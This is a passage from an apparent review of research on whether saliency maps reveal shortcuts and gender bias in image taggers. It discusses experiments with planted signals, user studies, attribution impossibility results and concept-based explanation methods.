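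Individual maps were harder to interpret. When the researchers moved the marker to an empty part of one picture, the detector reported a hydrant there, and the map highlighted the marker. In another picture, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle. Although the researchers had planted the marker themselves, they gave two explanations for this second map. In the paper's text, they attribute the error to the top of the hydrant, which resembles a bottle top, but in the caption they attribute both errors to the marker.

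Petsiuk and colleagues also noticed something they had not planted, though it was a modest discovery. The average map for "sink" had high values above the sink, which led them to realise that COCO's boxes for sinks leave out the tap. Grouping the maps automatically, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse pictures, revealed nothing unusual in COCO.

### Doctors and nurses with five degrees of bias

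*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* tests whether saliency maps can show how strong a bias is. The researchers trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses. Across the networks' training sets, the share of men ranged from 100% to 0% among the doctors and from 0% to 100% among the nurses. The researchers then inspected 200 Grad-CAM maps per network and counted a map as showing bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear specific to one gender.

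| Men among the doctors in training | Maps that showed bias | Share of those maps with a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 16% | 22% |
| 25% | 18% | 22% |
| 0% | 19% | 37% |

The average difference in accuracy between men and women was a few percentage points for the balanced network and 19 and 26 points for the two most biased ones, but the share of maps that showed bias hardly changed. An investigator who found 38 such maps out of 200 could not tell whether the network was severely biased, because the balanced network had 32.

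The share of wrong predictions is more informative. Assuming the inspected pictures had the same error rate as the whole test set, the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses mislabelled about 26% of the pictures whose maps did not show bias and 50% of those whose maps did. For the balanced network, both figures were about 22%. But this comparison requires the correct labels, and an investigator who has them and knows each person's gender can compare accuracy for men and women directly. The researchers add that checking a map for one kind of bias takes about as much work as labelling the picture.

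One shortcut can also make another harder to detect. The researchers trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using data that linked basketball to both men and red jerseys. Most maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which made the effect of gender difficult to estimate. A highlighted jersey also looks reasonable to anyone who does not already suspect that its colour matters.

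### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in their training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images labeled 97% of backgrounds without an animal as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

The researchers made maps with 15 methods and compared them with two reference maps using SSIM, which measures similarity patch by patch. The first reference marks the whole background and none of the animal. The second adjusts the first using the method's own map for the same background without the animal. Scores against the adjusted reference ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, which the researchers take as evidence that the maps identify the shortcut. This reasoning is partly circular, because the same method produces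 both the map and part of its reference.

The unadjusted reference is a more independent test. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08. Those two had done best in Hooker and colleagues' test, which removes pixels and retrains the model, so success in one test does not guarantee success in another.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. The median ratings for three kinds of map were as follows:

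| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned a background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the predictions and fail to identify defective models from maps. That fits the model trained with wrong labels, which testers rejected because it named the wrong breeds. It fits the model with the background shortcut less well, because for each kind of map, most testers of that model said their reason was that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. The maps made them doubtful, although some still recommended the model. Every tester saw maps, so the study cannot show how much doubt the predictions alone would have caused.

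### Tags, stripes and blur

A sky background is an easy shortcut to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the investigator has no idea what the shortcut is. They planted three signals in the training data, each marking one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

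To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted it as a shortcut model if it then switched more than 85% of those pictures to the marked class. A normal model switched fewer than 10% of the pictures, whichever signal was added.

They made maps with four methods and used SSIM for several comparisons, including these:

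- **Known signal:** the shortcut model's map for a picture with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score means that the map would confirm a suspicion.
- **Unknown signal:** the shortcut model's map for a picture without the signal, compared with the normal model's map for the same picture. A high score means that nothing in the map would warn the investigator.
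- **False alarm:** the normal model's map for a picture with the signal, compared with the ideal map. A high score means that the map would wrongly suggest a shortcut.

These are the average scores for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
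| Tag, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The researchers treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps for pictures with the tag match the ideal map moderately or well, and the results for stripes are similar. The maps for blur match the ideal map weakly at best, so they would be little help even to an investigator who suspected blur and chose blurred pictures.

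Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. Their results allow another interpretation, because the scores for three of the four methods fall within the range the paper defines as weak similarity, so the two models' maps did look different, even for pictures without the tag. But an investigator usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, and two normal models trained separately might also produce different maps. A map also cannot highlight a tag that is missing from the picture.

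The test for unknown signals therefore represents an investigator who has only clean pictures, perhaps from another hospital. Someone who sampled the training data would soon find the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the copyright tag because it appeared in the horse pictures they examined. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the negative conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective.

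Saliency maps can also give false alarms, seeming to highlight a tag that the model ignores. Across the three image collections, maps from normal models had SSIM scores of 0.41 to 0.81 against the ideal map for the tag. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the score was 0.76 for models that ignored the tag and 0.71 for models that relied on it. SSIM may exaggerate the similarity because the ideal map for a small tag is almost entirely black, as are many saliency maps, but that would affect both kinds of model. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it until the investigator has compared the map with one from a model that ignores the tag, or has removed the tag and run the model again.

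Adebayo and colleagues also ran a larger study of human readers, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. One was a SmoothGrad map. Another was TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the investigator defines with example pictures. The third was a list of the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median rating on the same five-point scale:

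| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanation methods led participants to clearly reject the shortcut model, although SmoothGrad maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. Adding a warning did not lower the rating further for participants with SmoothGrad maps. The median rating fell to 2 only among participants who had both a warning and TCAV.

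### A theorem about maps that add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that saliency methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot be guaranteed to show whether a small change to a feature would change the score.

Completeness, as before, means that the map's values add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's score, or minus the average of the baselines' scores if there are several. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, it gives every feature the same value that feature would get if its own function were the whole model.

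The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a model that depends on the brightness of a single pixel. Suppose the brightness is 0.8, the score there is 0.5, and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness fixes the pixel's value in the map at 0.5 minus the score for black. Here are four possible models:

| Effect of a small change around 0.8 | Score for black | Score at 0.8 | Value in the map |
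|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The map depends on the scores at 0 and 0.8, but the question is about the slope around 0.8. A large enough neural network can have any slope there with any value in the map, because its function can bend between the two points. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding functions of other pixels doesn't change this pixel's value in the map.

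An investigator who relies only on the map must therefore give the same answer for a sensitive model and an insensitive one. Bilodeau and colleagues express this with two rates, the share of insensitive models recognised as insensitive (specificity) and the share of sensitive models recognised as sensitive (sensitivity), each taken for the worst case among the possible models:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

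Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the map can guarantee a better result.

This theorem concerns guarantees across all the models that a network could represent. The taggers that people train might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three collections of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the map had predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. But one pixel is much smaller than a copyright tag or a truck, so these experiments provide little evidence about shortcuts of that size.

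The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM or occlusion maps, because their values need not add up to a difference between two scores. This does not show that either method is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients give the correct answer to the question if the change is small enough. The theorem also does not cover the effect of replacing a feature with its baseline value. In the one-pixel example, the map gives exactly that effect.

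*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for features that are strongly correlated, as a shortcut and the real object often are. It shows that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (Here "complete" describes a ranking, not values that add up.)

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature repeatedly and run the model each time. Suppose the score can change by at most L times the change in the feature. If the investigator tries n random changes of up to δ and looks for a change in the score of at least ε, the test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

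1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Investigators also have to choose the pixels first, so this approach can only confirm a shortcut they already suspect.

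### What people learn from the maps

Another way to test saliency maps is to ask whether they help people predict what a model will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a multi-label tagger would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar examples, including some that the tagger had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but nobody saw a map for the picture they were judging.

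The group with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for the group without. The difference is only just statistically significant and amounts to less than one picture in 14. Both groups overestimated the tagger, predicting that it would be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%.

The maps also changed what people noticed. When asked which features the tagger was sensitive to, the group without maps named parts of the animal or objects on it, such as ears, legs or a saddle, in 55% of their answers. The group with maps did so in 84% of theirs, and mentioned the background and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps could distract people from properties that have no particular location, such as contrast or lighting. A shortcut based on blur would be easy to miss for the same reason.

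Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found a much larger benefit in one task. Their 1,150 participants first studied pictures with a model's predictions, and in most groups with saliency maps too. They then predicted the model's output for new pictures without maps. In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to work out this rule for themselves. The other tasks used leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify, and ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified. These are the shares of correct predictions in the last of three sessions:

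| Explanation during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map of what attracts the eye | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion map | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |

The second row is a control that uses a map unrelated to the model, so the benefit for huskies and wolves cannot come merely from seeing a map. That benefit is the best evidence in these studies that maps can help people discover a shortcut. The conditions were favourable, though, because there were only two classes and the model consistently used the background. On ImageNet, where the mistakes had no such simple cause, the maps gave no consistent benefit. Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

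*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people believe wrong predictions. Its 19 small studies had 950 participants in total and covered Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a picture with an explanation of the model's prediction, but not the name of the class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72% of the correct predictions for birds, but also 67% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet pictures, the figures were 71% and 55%.

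Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their study does not show that the maps caused it. Nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation, and with the class names hidden, doing so would have been pure guesswork. Alqaraawi and colleagues had a group without maps and found no difference in confidence, but they asked how confident people were in their own forecasts, not in the tagger's output. So neither study shows that maps make people more likely to trust a wrong tag.

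In another task, Kim and colleagues showed participants Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and asked which class was correct. Participants chose the right map 71% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26% of the time when it had not. Guessing would give 25%, so the maps gave them almost no help in finding the correct class when the model was wrong. They were better at identifying the class the model had predicted, and did so 54% of the time even when that prediction was wrong.

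Overlap scores did not predict which maps people found convincing. In the task with a single prediction, participants' confidence barely correlated with pointing game scores, the saliency mass inside the box or IoU.

### Shortcuts with a place of their own

The case for using saliency maps is strongest when the shortcut occupies its own part of the picture and the investigator knows what to look for. The marker on the hydrants, the hospital tag and the backgrounds behind the huskies and wolves were all in distinct parts of the picture. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues advised choosing pictures that contain the suspected signal and making the map for the class it goes with. For a tagger that might use trucks as evidence for "man", this means collecting pictures with trucks, including some with no man, and making maps for "man".

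An investigator who already suspects a particular shortcut can test it without a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the hospital tag to other pictures, and the same test can be done with a truck, though it takes some careful editing. Maps are more useful earlier, when the investigator is deciding which of the many objects in a photograph to edit. Petsiuk and colleagues would probably not have thought to test the tap without the average map for "sink".

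## What does a salient region leave unsaid about why a tag was applied?

Even if a saliency map is faithful and the reader notices everything it shows, the map gives only a location. To explain the tag, an investigator also has to find out what the tagger detected there, decide whether that is acceptable evidence, and check whether the tag would have been different without it.

### Several properties in one place

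If the map for "nurse" covers a person, the tagger may have used the face, the uniform, the pose or the colour of the skin. A finer map could separate the face from the uniform, but not skin colour from the shape of the face, because both occupy the same pixels. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure. Because a map contains no information about shape, colour or texture, the large overlap between their maps for "Eyeglasses" and "Male" could have arisen without a gender bias.

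*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimated the ages of people in three portraits. The saliency maps for all three highlighted the area around the eyes, but the network put one person in the 3 to 7 age group, another in the 25 to 32 group and the third in the over-60 group. According to the paper's analysis, the evidence was large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and mainly wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person.

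### Methods that try to name the property

Concept-based methods try to identify what the network detected as well as where. A concept here is a pattern inside the network that people can recognise, such as fur or stripes.

Achtibat and colleagues' method, concept relevance propagation, extends the layer-wise relevance propagation that Lapuschkin and colleagues used for the horse pictures. The older method passes relevance back from each unit j to the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

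R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, and z_j is the sum of these contributions. If R_j is 0.6 and two units contribute 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The new method adds a step at a chosen layer, where it passes relevance through only one channel (one learned filter) and sets the rest to zero. This gives a separate map for each channel. To show what a channel detects, the method collects the pictures in which that channel contributed most to the same prediction.

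For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head. In the separate maps, the dotted plumage on the body appeared to contribute most, along with a red spot and black eyes. But Achtibat and colleagues chose the names "dots" and "red spot" after looking at the example pictures, so the method still relies on human interpretation.

They also tested whether the explanations help people. They trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the picture and another not to, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction.

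| Explanation | Correctly said that the border mattered | Correctly said that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The concept method did best, though participants rated it the least clear. Participants knew about the border beforehand, so the study shows that concepts help confirm a suspected shortcut but leaves open whether they help discover one.

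CRAFT finds the concepts automatically. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start from the pictures that a network assigned to one class, including its mistakes, and cut them into random crops. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Record the network's activations for every crop in a table A, with one row per crop.
2. Approximate A by U · Wᵀ, where neither U nor W may contain negative numbers. The matrix W holds a small number of concepts, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop.
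3. Multiply the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, run the rest of the network, and measure how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for.
4. Make a saliency map for each important concept.

A network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT's two main concepts were dirt and something like ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. An ordinary saliency map could highlight the trousers without showing why they would count as evidence for a shovel.

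Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three tasks from Colin and colleagues' study, in which people learn to predict a model's output. The ImageNet task involved two kinds of fox. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions:

| Explanation during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
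| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

For huskies and wolves, concepts alone helped about as much as Grad-CAM, and concepts with maps helped much more than either. People evidently benefited from knowing both the location and the property. For leaves, CRAFT led SmoothGrad by only about one percentage point. For foxes, people with CRAFT did little better than guessing and worse than people with no explanation.

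The concepts are only moderately clear to people. Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops, one of which belonged to a different concept from the others, and asked them to find it. Laypeople succeeded 61% of the time and machine-learning experts 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. Splitting the concepts into narrower ones raised these figures to 67% and 75%. A concept made of face crops could still combine skin colour, make-up and expression, so someone investigating stereotyping may still not know which of these led to the tag.

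### Which region ought to count

An overlap score can count for or against a tagger only after someone has decided where the evidence should come from. For "snowboard", the board is the obvious region, but it is often half buried, and then the surrounding snow is also a sensible reason to prefer "snowboard" to "skateboard". The same snow is bad evidence when the picture contains no board. We can't tell from the share of the map that falls on the slope whether the context helps to identify something visible or substitutes for something missing.

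"Nurse" is harder because the wrong evidence may be inside the box. A box around the whole person would give a high score to a tagger that relied on faces and hair, as Selvaraju and colleagues' first network seems to have done. A box around the uniform would give that tagger a low score, but it would also give a low score to one that relied on a drip stand or a hospital bed. Those objects are reasonable evidence for "hospital" but weaker evidence for "nurse", since patients and visitors also appear beside hospital beds.

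For "woman", Burns and colleagues treat the person as the right region, which makes sense when the alternative is a laptop or a kitchen. But a tagger that applies "woman" to anyone with long hair also gets a high overlap score, even though its rule is a stereotype too. One could also argue that no region is right for this tag. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020), in *To “See” is to Stereotype*, report that Google removed gender tags from its image service in February 2020 on the grounds that appearance does not reveal a person's gender.

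Banning all evidence associated with gender would not work either. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, found that skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the objects in COCO that most strongly predicted the label "male", but a tagger needs to use the snowboard to apply the tag "snowboard". They advise deciding which gender cues are permissible for each use, in consultation with the people affected. Investigators measuring overlap should make that decision before anyone sees the maps, because otherwise they can choose the region that gives the result they prefer.

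### Tags that come from words

A generative model may choose a tag mainly because it fits the preceding words. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using pictures and sentences with one word missing. In their leading example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may answer "volleyball", the word it would choose without the picture.

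Fang and colleagues made no saliency maps, but the example shows how one could mislead. A map for "volleyball" might well overlap perfectly with the men's ball, and the tag would be correct for the picture as a whole. But the sentence wrongly suggested a connection between volleyball and the women, and a map of the ball would not reveal that error.

To find out what the models had recognised, the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions about each picture. They compared cases where a wrong guess from the text survived the addition of the picture with cases where the picture corrected it. These are the ranges across four models:

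| Questions answered correctly | Wrong guess survived | Picture corrected the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played? | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? | 16–30% | 53–61% |

The models usually recognised the right activity even when they then named the wrong one. However, the correct answer was "yes" in the first two rows and "no" in the third, so a bias towards "yes" would produce a similar pattern. That bias would affect both columns, so it does not by itself explain the large difference between them in the third row.

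Some models answered every question correctly and still completed the sentence wrongly. Fang and colleagues measured the pull of the words as

p = P(word chosen without the picture) / [P(word chosen without the picture) + P(correct word)]

with both probabilities taken from the text alone. At p = 0.99, the model finds its own guess 99 times as likely as the correct word. Among cases where the model had answered all the questions correctly, completions were right 90 to 96% of the time when p was at least 0.99, and 93 to 98% of the time when it was lower. All five models in this comparison showed a drop, of between 1.8 and 7.8 percentage points, but some of the groups were small. So words can override what a model has recognised, but in these tests they seldom did, and Fang and colleagues observe that the problem is harder to find in stronger models.

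The usual way of displaying saliency maps hides cases where a tag depends mostly on the words already written. Suppose a model has written "snow" and "goggles", and now gives "snowboard" a probability of 0.80 with a blank image and 0.84 with the real photograph. Integrated gradients, with the blank image as its baseline, would divide only the difference of 0.04 among the pixels. Once the software rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, the map can look the same as one that divides up 0.80. An investigator can avoid this by reporting the total before rescaling, or by running the model with the same preceding words and no picture.

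Another test keeps the picture and changes the words. Fang and colleagues changed "a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", which describes the same scene but makes the model's wrong guess less likely. They prepared 500 such pairs and found that rewording could change the answer, but they selected the pairs to show this effect, so the pairs don't indicate how often it occurs.

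### Testing a reading by changing the picture

To find out whether a tag depends on a highlighted region, an investigator has to change the picture and run the tagger again. There are several ways to do this:

- Covering the region removes everything in it, which tests the place but not the property.
- Swapping the background keeps the person and tests the context as a whole.
- Editing one attribute, as Muthukumar and colleagues did with skin tone, tests a property, provided that nothing else changes.
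- Covering a control region of equal size shows how much the tagger reacts to any damage.

For a region R and several control regions C, the effect of interest is

effect(R) = [S(I) − S(I without R)] − average of [S(I) − S(I without C)]

Suppose the tag "nurse" has a score of 0.80, which falls to 0.50 when the investigator covers the face. Covering equal areas of wall and floor gives scores of 0.74 and 0.70, an average drop of 0.08. Subtracting this from the 0.30 drop for the face leaves an effect of 0.22. But wall and floor are weak controls because they contain little detail. If covering an equal area of the uniform lowers the score to 0.52, the face matters hardly more than another part of the person.

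### The same people in eight settings

Barlas and colleagues carried out a large background test on five commercial taggers. They used the same 597 studio portraits as Kyriakou and colleagues, cut out the people, and pasted each of them onto eight scenes without people. Online workers had rated the scenes from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The researchers counted a tagger's output as "woman" if it contained more feminine than masculine tags, as "man" in the opposite case, and otherwise as neutral. By their own description, 307 of the people were women and 290 were men. These are the counts for two of the taggers on a plain background and in five of the scenes:

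| Background | Rating | Clarifai: woman | Clarifai: man | Clarifai: neutral | Amazon: woman | Amazon: man | Amazon: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | | 128 | 359 | 110 | 329 | 67 | 201 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 | 115 | 112 | 9 | 46 | 542 |
| Baby nursery | 4 | 217 | 325 | 55 | 40 | 148 | 409 |
| University classroom | 5 | 173 | 283 | 141 | 126 | 348 | 123 |
| Sports bar | 7 | 250 | 307 | 40 | 31 | 43 | 523 |
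| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 17 | 404 | 176 | 0 | 208 | 389 |

When the same people moved from the dress shop to the garage, the number that Clarifai tagged as women fell from 370 to 17. The people did not change, so the scene must be responsible for the drop. This is stronger evidence of reliance on context than a map that highlights wedding dresses, and the comparison required no access to the model's internals.

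Barlas and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because Clarifai recognised women better in the dress shop than on the plain background. Their F1 scores imply that the number of women it tagged correctly, out of 307, rose from about 128 to about 298. But the number of men it tagged correctly fell from about 289 to about 115, so the total hardly changed.

The workers rated the sports bar as masculine, yet Clarifai tagged people as women almost twice as often there as on the plain background, and the F1 scores imply that it tagged 517 of the 597 people correctly. A studio portrait on white may be unusual for a tagger, so almost any ordinary scene might improve its results. Comparing the dress shop with the garage avoids this problem because both pictures have a pasted background.

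Amazon's results are harder to interpret. Its tagger returned neutral descriptions for 542 people in the dress shop, but taggers return a limited number of tags, so words such as "shop" may have displaced "woman". A score for each tag would show whether a missing tag had been displaced or rated unlikely.

The researchers used only one picture of each setting, so nobody can tell whether Clarifai responded to the dresses, the colours or the layout of the shop. They also acknowledge that the composites may look artificial. The tagger might respond differently to real photographs of brides and mechanics.

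### Unnatural pictures and substitute cues

Image-generating models can make more realistic edits, but they may also make unintended changes, such as altering the clothes or pose when turning a man into a woman. For this reason, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, used only simple edits, such as blurring the background or blacking out objects. They asked generative models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured the difference in how often the models answered "yes" for pictures of men and pictures of women. Masking 10% of the objects changed this difference by an average of 20% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision.

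Changes in brightness mostly altered the gap by less than 10%, which provides a rough control. Masking objects that have no association with gender would be a better one, because black patches damage a picture differently from dim light. Some of the results also look unstable. For Qwen2-VL on one set of pictures, masking 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects changed the gap by 41%, 2% and 69%. An investigator who tried only one percentage could have reported that objects matter a great deal or hardly at all.

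Even a perfect edit can give the wrong answer if the tagger can use other evidence. Meister and colleagues show how much other evidence there is by training networks to predict whether the person in a COCO picture was labelled "female" or "male", each time from a different part of the information in the picture. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher "female" score to a random picture labelled "female" than to a random one labelled "male". Guessing gives 50%.

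| Information available to the network | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The picture with the person's exact shape filled in | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's outline alone | 74.8% |
| The picture with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

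Covering the person therefore leaves many clues to the gender label. If a tagger still applies "woman", it may have used the person in the original picture and switched to the handbag only when the person was covered. Filling in the person's exact shape leaves more information than a rectangle does, partly because the outline remains visible, as it did in Burns and colleagues' test with blanked-out people. A rectangle hides the outline but also covers nearby objects, so the result reflects slightly more than the person's removal.

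Meister and colleagues trained new networks for each kind of altered picture, as ROAR does, so their figures don't show which of the remaining cues any existing tagger uses. An investigator has to remove cues in combination to find that out, because removing one at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other, just as an occlusion map can miss both of two snowboards. With five possible cues, there are 32 combinations for every picture.

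### A watermark on a safe

Achtibat and colleagues describe a case in which a map and a test seem to disagree. An ImageNet network correctly labelled a photograph of a safe, and the map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. A reader would naturally conclude that the network recognised the watermark instead of the safe. To test this, the researchers edited the network rather than the picture, switching off one after another the 20 filters that contributed most to the prediction in that area. The network could still recognise the safe without these filters, even though they had helped the prediction.

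Both results can be right, because the map divides up the score that the network computed with the watermark present, while the test shows what the network can do without those filters. Together they suggest that the watermark supported the label "safe" in this picture but was not necessary for it. It would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores watermarks, because one of the same filters responded to them in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers.

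Achtibat and colleagues go further and infer that the network works properly on safes without watermarks. One picture is too little evidence for that. Other filters may also have detected the watermark. The filters they switched off also have other uses, and one responds to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs.

Editing the picture would show more, especially if the investigator also covers the safe. Here are two sets of scores that a tagger might produce for "safe":

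| Picture | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and watermark | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Safe only | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Watermark only | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the watermark lowers the score by only 0.05 for both taggers, so that test alone would understate how much the watermark matters to tagger A. With a threshold of one half, tagger A would also apply "safe" to a picture that contains the watermark but no safe. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this kind of error when they pasted the copyright tag from the horse pictures onto a picture of a sports car.

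## What happens when a tagger is trained to raise its overlap score?

Several research groups have trained taggers to raise their overlap score by penalising the network whenever the map for a tag such as "skateboard" falls on the wrong part of the picture. Some of these taggers recognise objects better in unusual surroundings. But a high overlap score is no longer independent evidence of this improvement, because training can raise the score either by changing which parts of the picture the tagger relies on or by changing only the map.

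The second is possible because each cell in the last feature maps of a deep network receives information from a large part of the picture. Suppose only two cells of a class activation map for "skateboard" matter, one over the rider and one over the board:

| Network | Rider's cell | Board's cell | Tag score | Mass on the board | Score with the rider covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
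| Evidence changed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Only the map changed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

In the last network, earlier layers carry evidence about the rider to the board's cell. Its map is as good as the second network's, but the network still can't recognise a skateboard without a rider. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the same warning in its title.

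### Penalising gradients in the wrong place

An early version of this kind of training comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter, and the training loss gains a second term:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here A_d is 1 if pixel d should not matter and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the probability of class k. The penalty shrinks gradients at the pixels where A_d is 1. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients at the pixels that should matter, because a confident network may have small gradients even there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

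The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right and 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares.

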